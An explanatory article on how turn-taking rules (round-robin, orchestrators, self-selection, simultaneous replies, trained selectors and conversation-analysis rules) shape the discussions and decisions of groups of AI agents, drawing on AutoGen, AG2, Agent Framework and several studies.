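# How turn-taking rules shape what groups of AI agents decide

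## What is a turn-taking rule in a group of AI agents?

A turn-taking rule determines which member of a group of AI agents writes the next message in a shared conversation, when it does so, and which earlier messages it can see before writing. Every group of agents that talks has such a rule, even if its designers gave it little thought, because a language model produces text only when a program calls it. That program has to call the agents either in some order or all at once.

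Software for building these groups has been around for several years. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) described a toolkit in which a "group chat manager" picks the next speaker and passes the reply to the other agents. *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (Microsoft, 2026) announced stable versions of five ways to coordinate agents, including a moderated group chat. The AI Village, a more public example, has a group chat that runs for four hours every weekday. Each agent operates its own internet-connected computer, and the group takes on projects such as organizing a park cleanup (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). Research has grown too. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies in which agents argue over a shared task and found 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025, even though the search stopped in July 2025.

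### Agents, transcripts and turns

An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that a developer has given a role and instructions. It writes messages and may use tools such as web search. The agents in a group are often more alike than their roles suggest. In 81.5% of the designs that Motger and colleagues examined, all the agents in a debate ran on the same model, and in 44.4% they also shared the same persona. Agents that share a model and a persona differ mostly in the text they have received when they write.

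Most of that text is the transcript, the record of messages so far, which each agent reads before it writes. An agent usually has no other memory of the discussion, so the software pastes the earlier messages into the model's input each time it calls the model.

A turn is one agent's message, together with everything the agent does between getting the chance to speak and posting it. In the trip-planning system in *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), an agent may search the web, ask another agent a question and review the discussion before it ends its turn by proposing an itinerary, declaring itself satisfied or passing. The floor is the right to post the next message. A round is one cycle in which every agent that is due to speak has spoken, but not all papers count rounds this way. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test environment for teams of agents, counts each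 scheduled step as a round, so a round is a single message when agents speak one at a time. Five rounds among three agents can therefore mean five messages in one paper and fifteen in another.

Order can matter because of how an agent produces a message. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Kikuta uses, the message at step *s* is

*message*ₛ = *p*(*persona*, *H*ₛ₋₁)

where *p* is the language model behind the agent, *persona* is its role and instructions, and *H*ₛ₋₁ is the history up to that point. The output is usually a draw from a range of possible messages, some likelier than others, so the same input can yield different wordings on different runs. Change *H*, though, and the range itself changes. Suppose two neighbouring speakers swap places. One of them now writes without having read the other's message, and will probably write something different; that message then goes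 into the transcript, and everyone who speaks afterwards reads a different text. Three agents can speak in six different orders in a single round, and five agents in 120.

The turn-taking rule matters more for agents than for people in a meeting, because a person who is waiting to speak listens, thinks and can interrupt. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026), a paper on simulating social discussion, points out that under ordinary sequential turn-taking, agents think and speak only when their turn comes. An agent that holds a fact that would refute the last message can't act on it until its turn.

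The order of agents may not have a large effect in practice. On an easy question that every agent would answer the same way alone, a different order may change little beyond the phrasing. Experiments are needed to measure the effect, but Motger and colleagues found that researchers seldom control the order of agents as a variable, even though an early message can anchor later ones.

### The five families of rule

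Under round-robin, agents speak in a fixed, repeating order, and each sees the messages posted before its own. Some systems shuffle the order instead, so no agent always goes first.

An orchestrator is a program or model that chooses the next speaker. It may also ask the questions and end the discussion. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which simulates a jury of twelve agents, uses a language model to choose each speaker. The model has a built-in preference for one dissenting juror and keeps choosing that juror even when that juror is in the minority.

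In current-speaker selection, the agent that has just spoken names the next speaker. In self-selection, agents decide for themselves whether to speak, often by bidding a number based on how much they want the next turn.

With simultaneous responses, all agents answer each round without seeing one another's answers from that round. They can read those answers in the next round, if there is one.

The distinction between choosing someone else to speak and choosing oneself is older than language models. *Everything Counts* (2025) explains that conversation analysts, who study how people organize talk, separate "other-selection" from self-selection when they describe how the next speaker gets a turn. In human talk, the rules are norms that participants enforce or negotiate among themselves. In a group of AI agents, a program usually enforces the rules, so an agent cannot speak out of turn.

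Papers use different names for the rules. *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for instance, calls an orchestrator an "instructor". The table matches its terms with those of two other works; a dash means that the work has no close equivalent.

| Family | Park and colleagues | Kikuta | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | Round robin | Round robin | One-by-one (ordered) |
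| Orchestrator | Coordinator-selected speaker | Facilitating | Instructor-led participation |
| Current-speaker selection | Current-speaker selection | Inviting | – |
| Self-selection | – | Volunteer option | Selective participation |
| Simultaneous responses | Simultaneous responses | Parallel (for votes only) | Simultaneous talk |

Real systems mix these families of rules. Park and colleagues also test a "broadcast query", in which an orchestrator sends one question to every agent and all of them reply at once. They do not present their set of rules as complete. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, agents spoke in sequence in 42.4% of designs, simultaneously in 47.0%, and alternated between the two in 8.0%.

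### What a rule settles

Wang and colleagues frame the design problem as the question "who speaks, when, to whom, and with what context?" For a group that shares one conversation, the problem is to decide who speaks, what they can see, how often they speak and when the conversation ends. The names for families of rules, such as round-robin, mostly describe who speaks, so two systems described as round-robin can differ on the other three.

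Designs differ in how much of the conversation each agent sees. In Microsoft's group chat, according to its documentation, all agents see the full history, and the orchestrator sends each reply to every other agent before it picks the next speaker. Wang and colleagues compare giving agents the full log of the last round with giving them a summary, which either each agent writes for itself or the instructor writes for everybody. Summaries save computation, because otherwise a model has to process the whole transcript again at every turn. But later speakers lose any fact that the summary omits, unless the agent that holds it brings it up again. About 86% of the designs in the survey by Motger and colleagues pass messages on word for word, which avoids this risk.

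How often agents speak depends partly on how many calls are available. *Think-Before-Speak* calculates the calls needed for sequential talk by multiplying the number of agents by the number of rounds. Four agents need twelve calls for three rounds. If the limit stays at twelve and the group grows to six, each agent gets only two turns. An orchestrator or a self-selection rule can divide the same twelve calls unevenly, which helps if the right agents speak more and hurts if an agent with something important never gets a turn. Kikuta's system lets the user choose between a "balancing" option, which gives every agent one turn per cycle, and a "volunteer" option, which lets agents skip their turns.

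The simplest way to end a discussion is to cap the number of turns. Many systems add a test of agreement. Kikuta's meetings end when all the agents, one after another, say they are satisfied with the current plan, and a new proposal resets the count. The jury in *12 Angry AI Agents* votes every twelve turns and stops when the vote is unanimous, or when three votes in a row show no change, which counts as a hung jury. An orchestrator can also decide that the group has talked enough. This gives whoever runs the orchestrator a good deal of power, because the last agent to speak is the last one who can correct a mistake.

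A final decision maker, which may be a vote or a single agent, then turns the finished transcript into an answer. This role is separate from the turn-taking rule, but experiments often change both together. In Park and colleagues' set-up, an agent that took no part in the discussion decides after a round-robin, whereas the orchestrator decides in the discussions it runs. A difference in results between those two arrangements could come from the speaking order, the decision maker or the questions the orchestrator asks.

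### One question under two rules

In one of Park and colleagues' tasks, a team must work out an employer's payroll tax, and only one agent has the record of a $5,012 payment to a worker named George. A smaller version of the task can show how a turn-taking rule affects a transcript. George's payment comes from their task, and everything else in the example is invented.

Three agents have to decide whether an employer owes payroll tax for the year. The law agent has the legal rule, under which the tax is due once total wages pass $6,000. The payroll agent has a payroll sheet that lists $3,000 in wages. The ledger agent has a bank ledger with dozens of entries, including a payment to George, who is not on the payroll sheet. That payment brings total wages to $8,012, so the employer owes the tax, although it would seem not to without the ledger.

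Suppose the agents speak in a round-robin, in the order law, payroll, ledger. The law agent has only the question to read, and posts the $6,000 threshold. The payroll agent reads that message, compares the threshold with the $3,000 on its sheet and writes that no tax is due. The ledger agent reads both messages, which give it a reason to look for wages among its entries. It finds George's payment, adds it to the $3,000 and writes that the employer does owe the tax. The transcript contains a wrong conclusion, followed by a correction that shows the sum.

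The same round-robin can go differently if it starts at the other end. The ledger agent now speaks first, with no threshold or payroll figure to suggest which of its entries matter. If it mentions George, the payroll agent can add up the wages, the law agent can apply the threshold, and nobody writes the wrong answer. But it may post a general description of the ledger that leaves him out, and if the discussion then stops after one round, the decisive fact never reaches the transcript.

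With simultaneous responses, each agent sees only the question. The law agent posts the threshold and the payroll agent posts a total of $3,000. The ledger agent has the same difficulty as when it spoke first, but suppose it does report George's payment. The transcript then contains all the facts, and no agent has drawn a false conclusion from only some of them, but none has added up the wages. The final decision maker has to notice that the $5,012 counts as wages, add it to the payroll total and compare the result with the threshold. A second round would let the agents do this themselves, but would take three more calls.

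The example is too small to show which rule is better, and real models might behave differently at any of these steps. It does illustrate the three outcomes used here to compare rules. Decision quality is how often the group reaches the right answer, which here is that the tax is due. The spread of errors depends on whether later speakers accept a mistake or correct it. In the first round-robin, the ledger agent corrected the payroll agent, but it could just as easily have accepted "no tax is due" and never searched its ledger. Manipulation is deliberately using the rule to steer the result. An employer who controlled the orchestrator could get the answer they wanted by ending the discussion after the payroll agent's message, without changing anything the agents wrote.

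## How does an orchestrator or a fixed order decide who speaks?

None of the three payroll agents chose who spoke first. When the rule comes from outside like this, a program picks each speaker, and it can be anything from one line of arithmetic to a second language model that reads the whole transcript. Simple programs are predictable and need little compute, but they don't use what the agents write. Programs that read the messages usually need more compute, and they can pick the wrong agent.

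### Fixed and random order

A round-robin needs only a list of agents and a counter. In sample code that Microsoft publishes for Agent Framework, the next speaker's place on the list is

*place* = *k* mod *n*

where *k* is the number of the current turn (counting from zero), *n* is the number of agents, and "mod" means the remainder after division. With three agents, the places run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. AG2's *GroupChat*, a guide to an open-source toolkit that grew out of AutoGen, describes the same rule, with agents speaking in the order in which the developer listed them. A developer who lists them in whatever order they come to mind has therefore also decided who speaks first.

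A fixed order needs no model calls to choose a speaker, and anyone can work out in advance who will post message 40. Every agent gets to speak unless the discussion stops before the first round ends. The weakness is that replies can arrive late. In a group of ten, if an agent puts a question to the one that spoke just before it, eight others take their turns before the answer arrives. Each of those turns uses a model call, even if the agent has nothing to add.

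AG2 can also pick each speaker at random, which removes the fixed advantage of a place on the list but may leave some agents out. If five agents share ten messages, and each draw is independent with equal chances, any given agent has an 11% chance of never speaking (0.8¹⁰), and the chance that at least one agent never speaks is 48%. Shuffling the list once per round avoids this problem. In AG2's "manual" pattern, a person picks every speaker, which is practical only when someone is willing to follow the whole discussion.

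### Letting a model choose

In AG2's default pattern, "automatic", a language model picks the next speaker. The design comes from Wu and colleagues, whose group chat manager selects an agent, collects its reply and broadcasts it to the other agents. The manager repeats this until the chat reaches its limit or a message contains an agreed stop phrase.

The selecting model receives each agent's name and description, the transcript so far, and then a request to pick the next speaker. It returns a name, so AG2 won't start a chat in which two agents have the same name. If a selection fails, AG2 tries up to two more times by default.

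The description matters because it may be the only information the selector has about an agent that hasn't spoken yet. If the developer doesn't write one, AG2 uses the agent's own instructions, which its guide warns may not be the best choice. Instructions tell an agent how to do its job, but the selector has to decide when to call on it. In AG2's lesson-planning example, the reviewer's instructions explain how to check a plan against the fourth-grade curriculum and limit the reviewer to three recommended changes. Its description says only that it provides one round of reviews for the planner to act on. The other agents don't see these descriptions unless the developer turns on an option that introduces all the agents at the start.

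Using a model to select each speaker adds a call to every turn. Twelve calls produce twelve messages in a round-robin but only six with model selection, because the other six are used to choose speakers. The selector also has to read a longer transcript each time, and its choices are hard to predict. *Group Chat and Speaker Selection*, an online course, notes that the same prompt can produce different speakers on different runs and advises against model selection where a system must be strictly deterministic.

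The selector can also overlook an agent entirely. In the payroll example, it would have no way of knowing that the bank ledger contains a payment to George. A description such as "holds the bank ledger" gives it little reason to call on that agent in a discussion about a payroll sheet, and the law and payroll agents could settle the matter between themselves. (Whoever writes the descriptions can also tilt the choice on purpose.)

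In 2023, Wu and colleagues ran a small pilot comparing two ways to word the selector's prompt, using 12 complex tasks they had written. One task was to find the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at its highest, then save the result to a file. The group consisted of a stand-in for the user, an engineer that wrote code, a critic that reviewed it and an executor that ran it. One prompt presented the selection as role-play. The other put the roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task into a single prompt. The pilot also included a third set-up with only two agents, an assistant and a stand-in for the user.

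| Set-up | Tasks solved, GPT-3.5-turbo | Tasks solved, GPT-4 | Average calls, GPT-3.5-turbo | Average calls, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 8 | 9 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Group chat, role-play prompt | 9 | 11 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Group chat, task prompt | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The role-play prompt solved two more tasks than the task prompt with GPT-3.5-turbo and three more with GPT-4. With only 12 tasks, gaps of that size could easily be luck. Wu and colleagues credit the role-play prompt with needing fewer model calls, but in their figures the task prompt needed fewer. The clearest difference is that the two-agent chats failed to stop properly on nine tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo and three with GPT-4, while the group chats always stopped. Both models are long out of date, so the pilot is mainly of historical interest.

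### Controls around the selector

Most of the controls that developers can put around a selector take some of the choice away from the model. A custom selection function takes all of it. The example in AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows* has a planner, an engineer, an executor, a scientist that summarizes papers and a human administrator. After each message, the function checks who spoke last and searches the text for certain strings:

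- After the planner, the administrator speaks. If the reply contains "Approve", the engineer goes next.
- If the engineer posts Python code, the executor runs it. Otherwise the engineer continues.
- If the code fails, the engineer tries again. If it works, the scientist writes a summary for the administrator.

According to AG2, the function can also return the name of a built-in pattern, in which case the next speaker is chosen by a model, by a person, at random or in the fixed order, for that turn only. If the function returns nothing, the chat ends.

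A function like this uses no model calls and always picks the same speaker from the same transcript, but it only matches text. If the administrator types "approve" in lower case, the turn goes back to the planner. If the administrator writes "Approve once you fix step two", the engineer starts work on the unfixed plan. If the code fails every time, the engineer and the executor alternate until the chat reaches its cap of 20 rounds. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework has a similar sample, in which a researcher keeps the floor until it writes "I have finished", and only then can the writer speak.

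A transition graph lists which agents may speak after each agent, and the model picks from that list. In one of AG2's examples, agents that each perform one operation on a number, such as adding 1 or doubling it, have to turn 3 into 10. A quick way is to add 1 twice and then double the result, but the graph doesn't let the adding agent speak twice in a row, so a "number agent" has to repeat the number in between. In a larger example with three teams of three, members may hand over only to their own teammates, while team leaders may also hand over to one another. This permits 24 of the 72 possible handovers between two different agents.

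These graphs make a conversation more predictable but add some turns. A designer can also exclude an agent by accident, because an agent that appears on nobody's list can speak only if it opens the chat. In AG2, the graph restricts only who speaks next. Every agent still reads every message, including those from teams it can't reply to directly.

Limits on repeat speakers are simpler. In Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, part of a later version of AutoGen, the selector doesn't pick the same agent twice in a row unless no other agent is available or the developer allows repeats. AG2 has a similar setting but doesn't let developers combine it with a transition graph, presumably because the graph already specifies whether an agent may follow itself. These limits prevent monologues but don't stop two agents from continually trading turns.

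Developers can also filter the candidates before the model chooses. AG2's example is keeping an expensive agent out of the opening turn. When a message proposes running a particular function, another AG2 filter limits the choice to agents that have that function, which prevents one common kind of wrong choice.

### What became of AutoGen

AutoGen is no longer Microsoft's main toolkit for agents. In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, AutoGen maintainer Eric Zhu announced that it was merging with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit, to form Microsoft Agent Framework. AutoGen would still get critical bug fixes and security patches, but no significant new features. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework in April and urged AutoGen users to migrate. AutoGen's code repository now describes the toolkit as "community managed". AG2's developers also plan to put their current framework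 into maintenance mode and turn a separate beta version into AG2 1.0.

Group chat in Agent Framework still follows AutoGen's cycle. Microsoft describes the layout as a star with the orchestrator in the middle. Each agent keeps its own copy of the shared history, because different types of agent may store it differently. A developer supplies either a selection function or an orchestrator agent to choose the speaker. The orchestrator agent is a full agent with instructions and access to tools.

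The orchestrator's instructions can help ensure that no agent is left out. Microsoft's sample tells the orchestrator to start with the researcher, then have the writer compose the answer, and finish only after both have made a meaningful contribution. A separate condition ends the chat after four messages in case the orchestrator fails to stop it. Stopping conditions can go wrong in the same way as selection functions. Another Microsoft sample ends the discussion as soon as the reviewer's message contains "approve", so "I can't approve this" would also end it.

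Moving from AutoGen's graphs to the new workflows can leave agents with much less to read, even if the graph looks the same. According to Microsoft's migration guide, AutoGen's experimental GraphFlow feature broadcast every message to all agents and used the graph only to decide who acted next. The new workflows send each message along particular connections, so an agent without the right connection doesn't receive it.

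Agent Framework also offers the Magentic pattern, in which a manager writes a plan, assigns work to specialists and checks progress after each round. If the team gets stuck, the manager can reset and write a new plan. Microsoft's sample code limits a run to ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. Unlike a bar on repeat speakers, a progress check can catch two agents replying to each other without getting closer to a result, if the manager recognizes the lack of progress. Microsoft recommends its sequential and concurrent patterns for workflows that should stay deterministic.

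### Scoring the agents with a classifier

A selector doesn't have to write out a name. It can give each agent a score and hand the floor to the highest. FORMS, the system that Rodriguez-Vega, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Opinion*, built for live spoken debates between AI personas, does this with a classifier, a small model that assigns probabilities instead of generating text. In simplified notation, the score of agent *i* is

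*score*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ + *w* × *named*ᵢ

where *P*ᵢ is the classifier's estimate of how likely the latest message is to call for a response from agent *i*, given that agent's profile. The value of *named*ᵢ is 1 if the message mentions the agent by name and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w* is large enough for a direct address to beat any match of topic. The previous speaker can't win unless the message names it.

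Suppose that *w* is 1 and three personas are debating regulation: a privacy advocate, an engineer and an economist. After the advocate speaks, the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.7 to the advocate, 0.6 to the engineer and 0.2 to the economist. The advocate has just spoken, so the engineer speaks next. If the probabilities stay the same after each reply, the advocate and the engineer keep alternating and the economist stays silent. The human moderator can interrupt at any time and ask the economist a question by name, which raises the economist's score to 1.2.

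The bar on consecutive turns stops one speaker from monopolizing the floor, as Rodriguez-Vega and colleagues intended, but two agents can still do so together, as in the example. The override for names could make this worse, because two agents that keep addressing each other by name will keep getting the next turn. FORMS relies on the human moderator to help when an agent stays silent, but many groups of agents run without one.

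The classifier's main advantage is speed. On a consumer graphics card, it took about 18 milliseconds on average to choose a speaker, while the language model behind the personas took about 176 milliseconds just to begin a reply. Its choices should also be more repeatable than a generated name, because it always picks the agent with the highest score. However, the score depends only on the latest message and the agents' profiles, so the classifier may not pick an agent whose expertise bears on a claim from ten messages ago. The technical tests measured delay but not how often FORMS picked the right speaker.

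### Training the selector on successful runs

Another approach is to train a selector on choices that led to good results. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) does this for planning problems, where the system must turn a request in ordinary language into a formal plan. Its orchestrator, HALO, chooses among 21 agents, most of which repair a particular kind of fault, such as a syntax error or a missing fact about the starting situation. The agents take turns revising a shared plan without discussing it, and a separate program, the validator, checks whether each new version works.

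HALO handles the obvious cases with three fixed rules. If there is no formal description of the problem yet, it calls an emergency agent; if there is a syntax error, it calls the syntax agent; and if the plan is valid, it stops. These rules settle about 35% of decisions. For the rest, HALO gives a language model with eight billion parameters the request, the current plan, the error reports and up to ten previous choices of agent. The model outputs one number from 0 to 20, which stands for an agent.

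To get training data, Mangannavar and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-5-mini, act as orchestrator and kept only the runs that ended in a valid plan. They expanded about 200 successful runs to roughly 5,000 by rewording requests and renaming objects. Another model then removed runs with incoherent steps, which left about 2,000 runs containing 12,000 to 15,000 individual choices of agent. For each choice, the training penalty was −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that HALO's model gave to the agent chosen in the successful run. The penalty is small when the model favours that agent and grows quickly as *p* falls towards zero.

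The table compares HALO with two larger models that received only a prompt. All three had the same 21 agents to choose from.

| Measure | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on PlanBench | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Success on Natural Plan | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Success on classical planning | 93.0% | 93.0% (some problems only) | 95.8% |
| Orchestration cost per task | $0.18–0.22 | $0.06–0.08 | $0.004 |

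HALO did better than the model it learned from on all three sets of problems, at about a forty-fifth of the cost. Two likely reasons for the better results are that it learned only from successful runs and that it used three fixed rules. The prompted models didn't have those rules, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from training. The cost figures cover only choosing agents, not the six hours of training on eight data-center processors. Each decision takes less than 10 milliseconds, and the choices are fairly predictable because the model always picks the most likely agent.

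When Mangannavar and colleagues held back four of the eleven problem types during HALO's training, its success on those was up to about eight percentage points lower than on familiar types, with the largest drops where the vocabulary was most unusual. HALO may also seldom choose an agent that would help if GPT-5-mini rarely chose that agent in successful runs, because there are few examples to learn from. And it makes no progress when none of the 21 agents can fix the fault.

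The method would be harder to apply to a discussion. A valid plan shows that a run worked as a whole, but some of its turns may have contributed nothing. Training treats those turns as good choices unless the filters remove them. Discussions are likely to contain more of them, because an agent can agree at length without changing the outcome. Many questions that groups discuss also have no validator. Developers could train on questions with known answers, such as whether the employer owes payroll tax, but the selector would then have to work on questions where nobody can check the result.

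## Do the rules of human conversation help AI agents take turns?

People in ordinary conversation mostly talk one at a time, with little or no gap between speakers. They do this without a speaker list or a selector, and without fixing the order or length of turns beforehand. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974) studied recordings of natural talk and, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, proposed a short set of rules that would produce this pattern. The rules are attractive for groups of AI agents because they need no outside controller, but they describe people who can hear, and often see, one another.

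### The 1974 rules

In this model, a speaker builds a turn from units. A unit can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word, and listeners can usually tell from its beginning roughly how it will end. The end of a unit is a "transition-relevance place", where the floor may pass to someone else. Getting the floor entitles a speaker to one unit. When it ends, three rules apply in order:

1. If the speaker has selected someone, that person has the right and the obligation to speak next, and nobody else does.
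2. If the speaker hasn't selected anyone, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the floor.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may continue.

Under rule 1, the current speaker selects the next speaker, and under rule 2, the next speaker self-selects. If the current speaker continues, the rules apply again at the end of each further unit until the speaker changes.

The order of the rules prevents clashes. Suppose Ann asks Ben a question and Carol also wants to speak. If both rules applied at once, Ben and Carol would both have the right to speak next. Because rule 1 comes first, Carol has to wait. The order also pressures Ann to select Ben before her first unit ends, since Carol could otherwise start. According to Sacks and colleagues, this pressure tends to keep turns short in groups of three or more.

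People usually select the next speaker by starting an adjacency pair, a pair of matching utterances such as a question and an answer, an invitation and an acceptance, or a complaint and a denial. The person selected has to speak next, and what they say has to work as the second part of the pair. If Ann asks Ben where he was last night and nobody speaks, people attribute the silence to Ben. If he replies by talking about the weather, they will probably think he is avoiding the question.

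For her question to pick out Ben as the next speaker, Ann usually also has to use his name, look at him or show in some other way that she means him. Talking to someone doesn't by itself give them a special claim to the next turn. When Ben answers Ann, he is talking to her, but Carol may speak next.

Short questions such as "What?" or "Who?" select the previous speaker without a name or a glance. They let people clear up a misunderstanding at once, but they also tend to return the floor to whoever had it just before. Sacks and colleagues point out that if the previous speaker always got the next turn, one person would be left out in a group of three and two in a group of four. Human conversation therefore has a similar problem to the one in FORMS, where two personas could keep the floor between them.

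Sacks and colleagues place ways of organizing talk on a scale. Debates are at one end because their format fixes every turn in advance, and conversation is at the other because people settle one turn at a time. Chaired meetings fall in between because the chair speaks first and after every other speaker, and can use those turns to choose who goes next. Among groups of AI agents, a round-robin resembles the debate and an orchestrator resembles the chair. Fixing turns in advance can give everyone an equal share. Settling them one at a time keeps as many people as possible eligible for the next turn, but nothing in the rules equalizes the shares, so a designer who replaces a round-robin with the rules of conversation gives up the guarantee of equal turns.

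### What text agents lack

Adjacency pairs carry over to text easily because the question and the name of the agent being asked are both in the transcript. Many of the other rules depend on sound, sight and timing. Agents receive a message only when it is finished, so even a long message has just one transition-relevance place, at its end. Other agents can't interrupt, so the risk of losing the floor doesn't push an agent to be brief. The rule that the first to start gets the turn also means little when a program calls the agents, because it would reward whichever call happened to return first. Designers usually replace speed with a numeric bid.

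AI agents can't show whom they are addressing with a glance, as people in a room can, so they have to use names. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, found an explicit addressee in only about 20% of the turns they labelled in human conversation. GPT-4o's accuracy at recognizing the addressee was barely above chance. If agents wrote the way people talk, rule 1 would seldom apply, and a program would often miss the cases where it did. Telling agents to use names when they ask a question should help with both problems.

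Silence is harder to reproduce, because a person can let a chance to speak go by, but an agent that a program calls will normally write something. *When2Speak* (2026), which presents a set of artificial group conversations for training models, explains that silence can be better even when an agent has a useful answer, because the answer may interrupt the flow, duplicate another participant's role or make the conversation less coherent. It also describes an earlier 2026 benchmark by Bhagtani and colleagues, who turned recorded group talk into a series of decisions to speak or stay silent. They found that models needed explicit training to take turns in a way that suited the context.

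The 1974 rules also give people a reason to listen. Anyone who might want to speak has to follow each turn to find out whether it selects them or someone else. Agents don't need that incentive, because the software gives them the transcript. But even in text, a reply can show how its writer understood the previous message, so the first speaker can correct a misunderstanding right after it. Under a round-robin, the correction has to wait until the first speaker's turn comes around again, just as an answer does.

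### Four agents and a murder

*Who speaks next?* (Nonomura and Mori, 2025) built a version of the 1974 rules into a group of four agents and tested it on a commercial murder mystery game. The agents played former members of a college tennis team who reunite on an island, where someone kills a woman named Erika. Each agent had its own character's movements, secrets and goals, but only superficial information about the others. As in the payroll example, no agent started with enough information to work out the whole answer.

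The system follows the order of the human rules:

- Before each message, every agent writes a private thought, chooses "speak" or "listen", and rates the importance of speaking from 0 to 9.
- After each message, GPT-4o checks for the first part of an adjacency pair. If it finds one, it identifies the type and the agent addressed.
- An agent that has been addressed gets the next turn, and its prompt marks the coming message as a response.
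- If nobody has been addressed, the floor goes to the agent with the highest rating among those that chose to speak. A random draw settles ties.
- If every agent chose to listen, the previous speaker continues.

All this takes a good deal of computation. The pseudocode in the preprint *Who Speaks Next?* (Nonomura and Mori, 2024) uses seven model calls per message: four for the private thoughts, one for the message, one to extract facts for later use and one to look for an adjacency pair. The agents saw only the last five turns of the transcript, plus up to five stored facts that a search had returned as relevant.

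Nonomura and Mori compared this combined rule with two others. One gave each agent one turn per round, in random order, and the other used only self-selection. They ran 50 ten-message conversations under each rule.

| Rule | Messages leading to a breakdown, out of ten | Average score for sharing and reasoning (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order each round | Widely spread, from 1 to 8 | 5.89 (3.07) |
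| Self-selection only | Widely spread, from 1 to 8 | 4.61 (2.08) |
| Adjacency pairs, then self-selection | Clustered around 1 | 7.45 (4.13) |

GPT-4 counted the breakdowns, which included ignoring a question, changing the subject without explanation and repeating oneself. The combined rule led to significantly fewer breakdowns than either alternative. Claude and Gemini models judged more leniently but ranked the rules in nearly the same way.

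Three people with years of experience of such games read all 150 conversations in shuffled order to give the scores in the last column. The scoring guide in the 2024 preprint gives one point for a fact from a character's instructions, three for something sensitive or central to the case, five for completing a side mission and ten for revealing the truth about a murder. A single score therefore covers both sharing information and reasoning from it. The combined rule scored significantly higher than self-selection alone, but its lead over random order could be due to chance. The preprint had reported that lead as significant, but the journal version, for which Nonomura and Mori recruited the three outside scorers, did not.

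GPT-4 also rated the conversations from 1 to 5. The combined rule scored higher than both alternatives on cooperation and variety of opinions. On coherence, it scored higher than self-selection but not than random order, perhaps because a character who has to wait under random order can still answer eventually.

In the published example of random order, a character named Masato asks Takeshi about running from the beach. Two others question Takeshi before he gets a turn, and his reply leaves out the running. Masato has to ask again and gets an explanation in the ninth message. In the self-selection example, a character named Kozue posts seven of the ten messages and ends by asking Takeshi the same question twice in a row. She also asks Yukiko three questions, but Yukiko never gets a turn.

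Under the combined rule, every question to a named character gets a reply in the next message. But Kozue still asks nearly all the questions and speaks again after every answer but the last. The importance scores help explain this. Agents hardly used the lower part of the scale, and half of Kozue's ratings were 9, compared with 12% of Masato's. According to the scoring guide, Kozue is also Erika's murderer, so the character with the most to hide chose nearly all the questions the others had to answer.

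A turn-taking rule can make an agent speak next, but the agent may still not answer properly or say what it knows. Even under the combined rule, GPT-4 found about 40 ignored questions across the 50 conversations. In one exchange, Takeshi brought up a lipstick that Yukiko had been instructed to keep secret, and she changed the subject to a ring. Nonomura and Mori suggest that this may have been strategy, though the model may have lost track of the context.

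Following up every question can also keep a group on one subject for too long. In one low-scoring conversation, the agents spent six of their ten messages speculating about the lipstick. They never found out the truth about it, which was worth only three points, and other facts about the case never came up. The exchange reads naturally, but a random order might have moved the group on sooner.

The experiment is good evidence that giving an addressed agent the next turn reduces ignored questions, though this result is partly built into the measure, which counts an unanswered question as a breakdown. The combined rule gave the addressed agent the next turn and also told it to respond. Adding the same instruction to a fixed order might have achieved some of the improvement without changing who spoke. None of the three conditions used a selector like AutoGen's, which is the usual baseline for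 this kind of system.

The evidence on decision quality is weaker still. Nonomura and Mori didn't measure whether the agents identified the murderer, and they tested only one scenario, with models that are now old. Under random order, ten messages give each of the four agents only two or three turns, so a rule that gets answers quickly has an advantage that might shrink in a longer discussion.

### Predicting the next human speaker

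Researchers can also test whether models have learned the rules of conversation by stopping a recording of people talking and asking who will speak next. Hilgert and Niehues (2025), in *Next Speaker Prediction for Multi-Speaker Dialogue with Large Language Models*, built a system for this task that matched human performance. But the people in that comparison had only the text, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

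*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) used ten recorded meetings from the AMI corpus, in which four people play the members of a design team. After each utterance, a model had to judge whom the speaker was addressing and who would speak next. Twelve people did the same for parts of two meetings, watching a video with sound that paused after every utterance. Both models and people could name more than one likely next speaker.

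The F1 score for predicting the next speaker combines the share of named candidates who were right with how often the real next speaker was among those named. It counts only the moments when the speaker changed. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing gets 25. People scored 60.1. Qwen3-14B, an open model that received only text, scored higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also received sound and video, came close to the human score with 57.7.

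People were better at the other judgments. They identified the addressee 66.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Gemini, and correctly predicted whether the speaker would change 75.0% of the time, compared with 69.8%. A program needs to identify the addressee to apply rule 1, so the models' advantage is in a different skill from the one that rule requires.

That advantage seems to come mostly from using the earlier conversation. Over all ten meetings, Qwen3-14B's score for predicting the next speaker fell from 51.1 to 36.9 when Fukuda and colleagues removed everything before the current utterance. It rose to 67.7 when they added labels for where the speaker was looking. Gemini apparently made poor use of the video. On the two meetings that people also judged, its score rose from 57.7 to 64.8 without sound or video. Fukuda and colleagues cite a similar result from another 2026 study, by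 T. Mori, Inoue and colleagues, in which adding images did not clearly improve predictions of who would speak next in three-person conversations.

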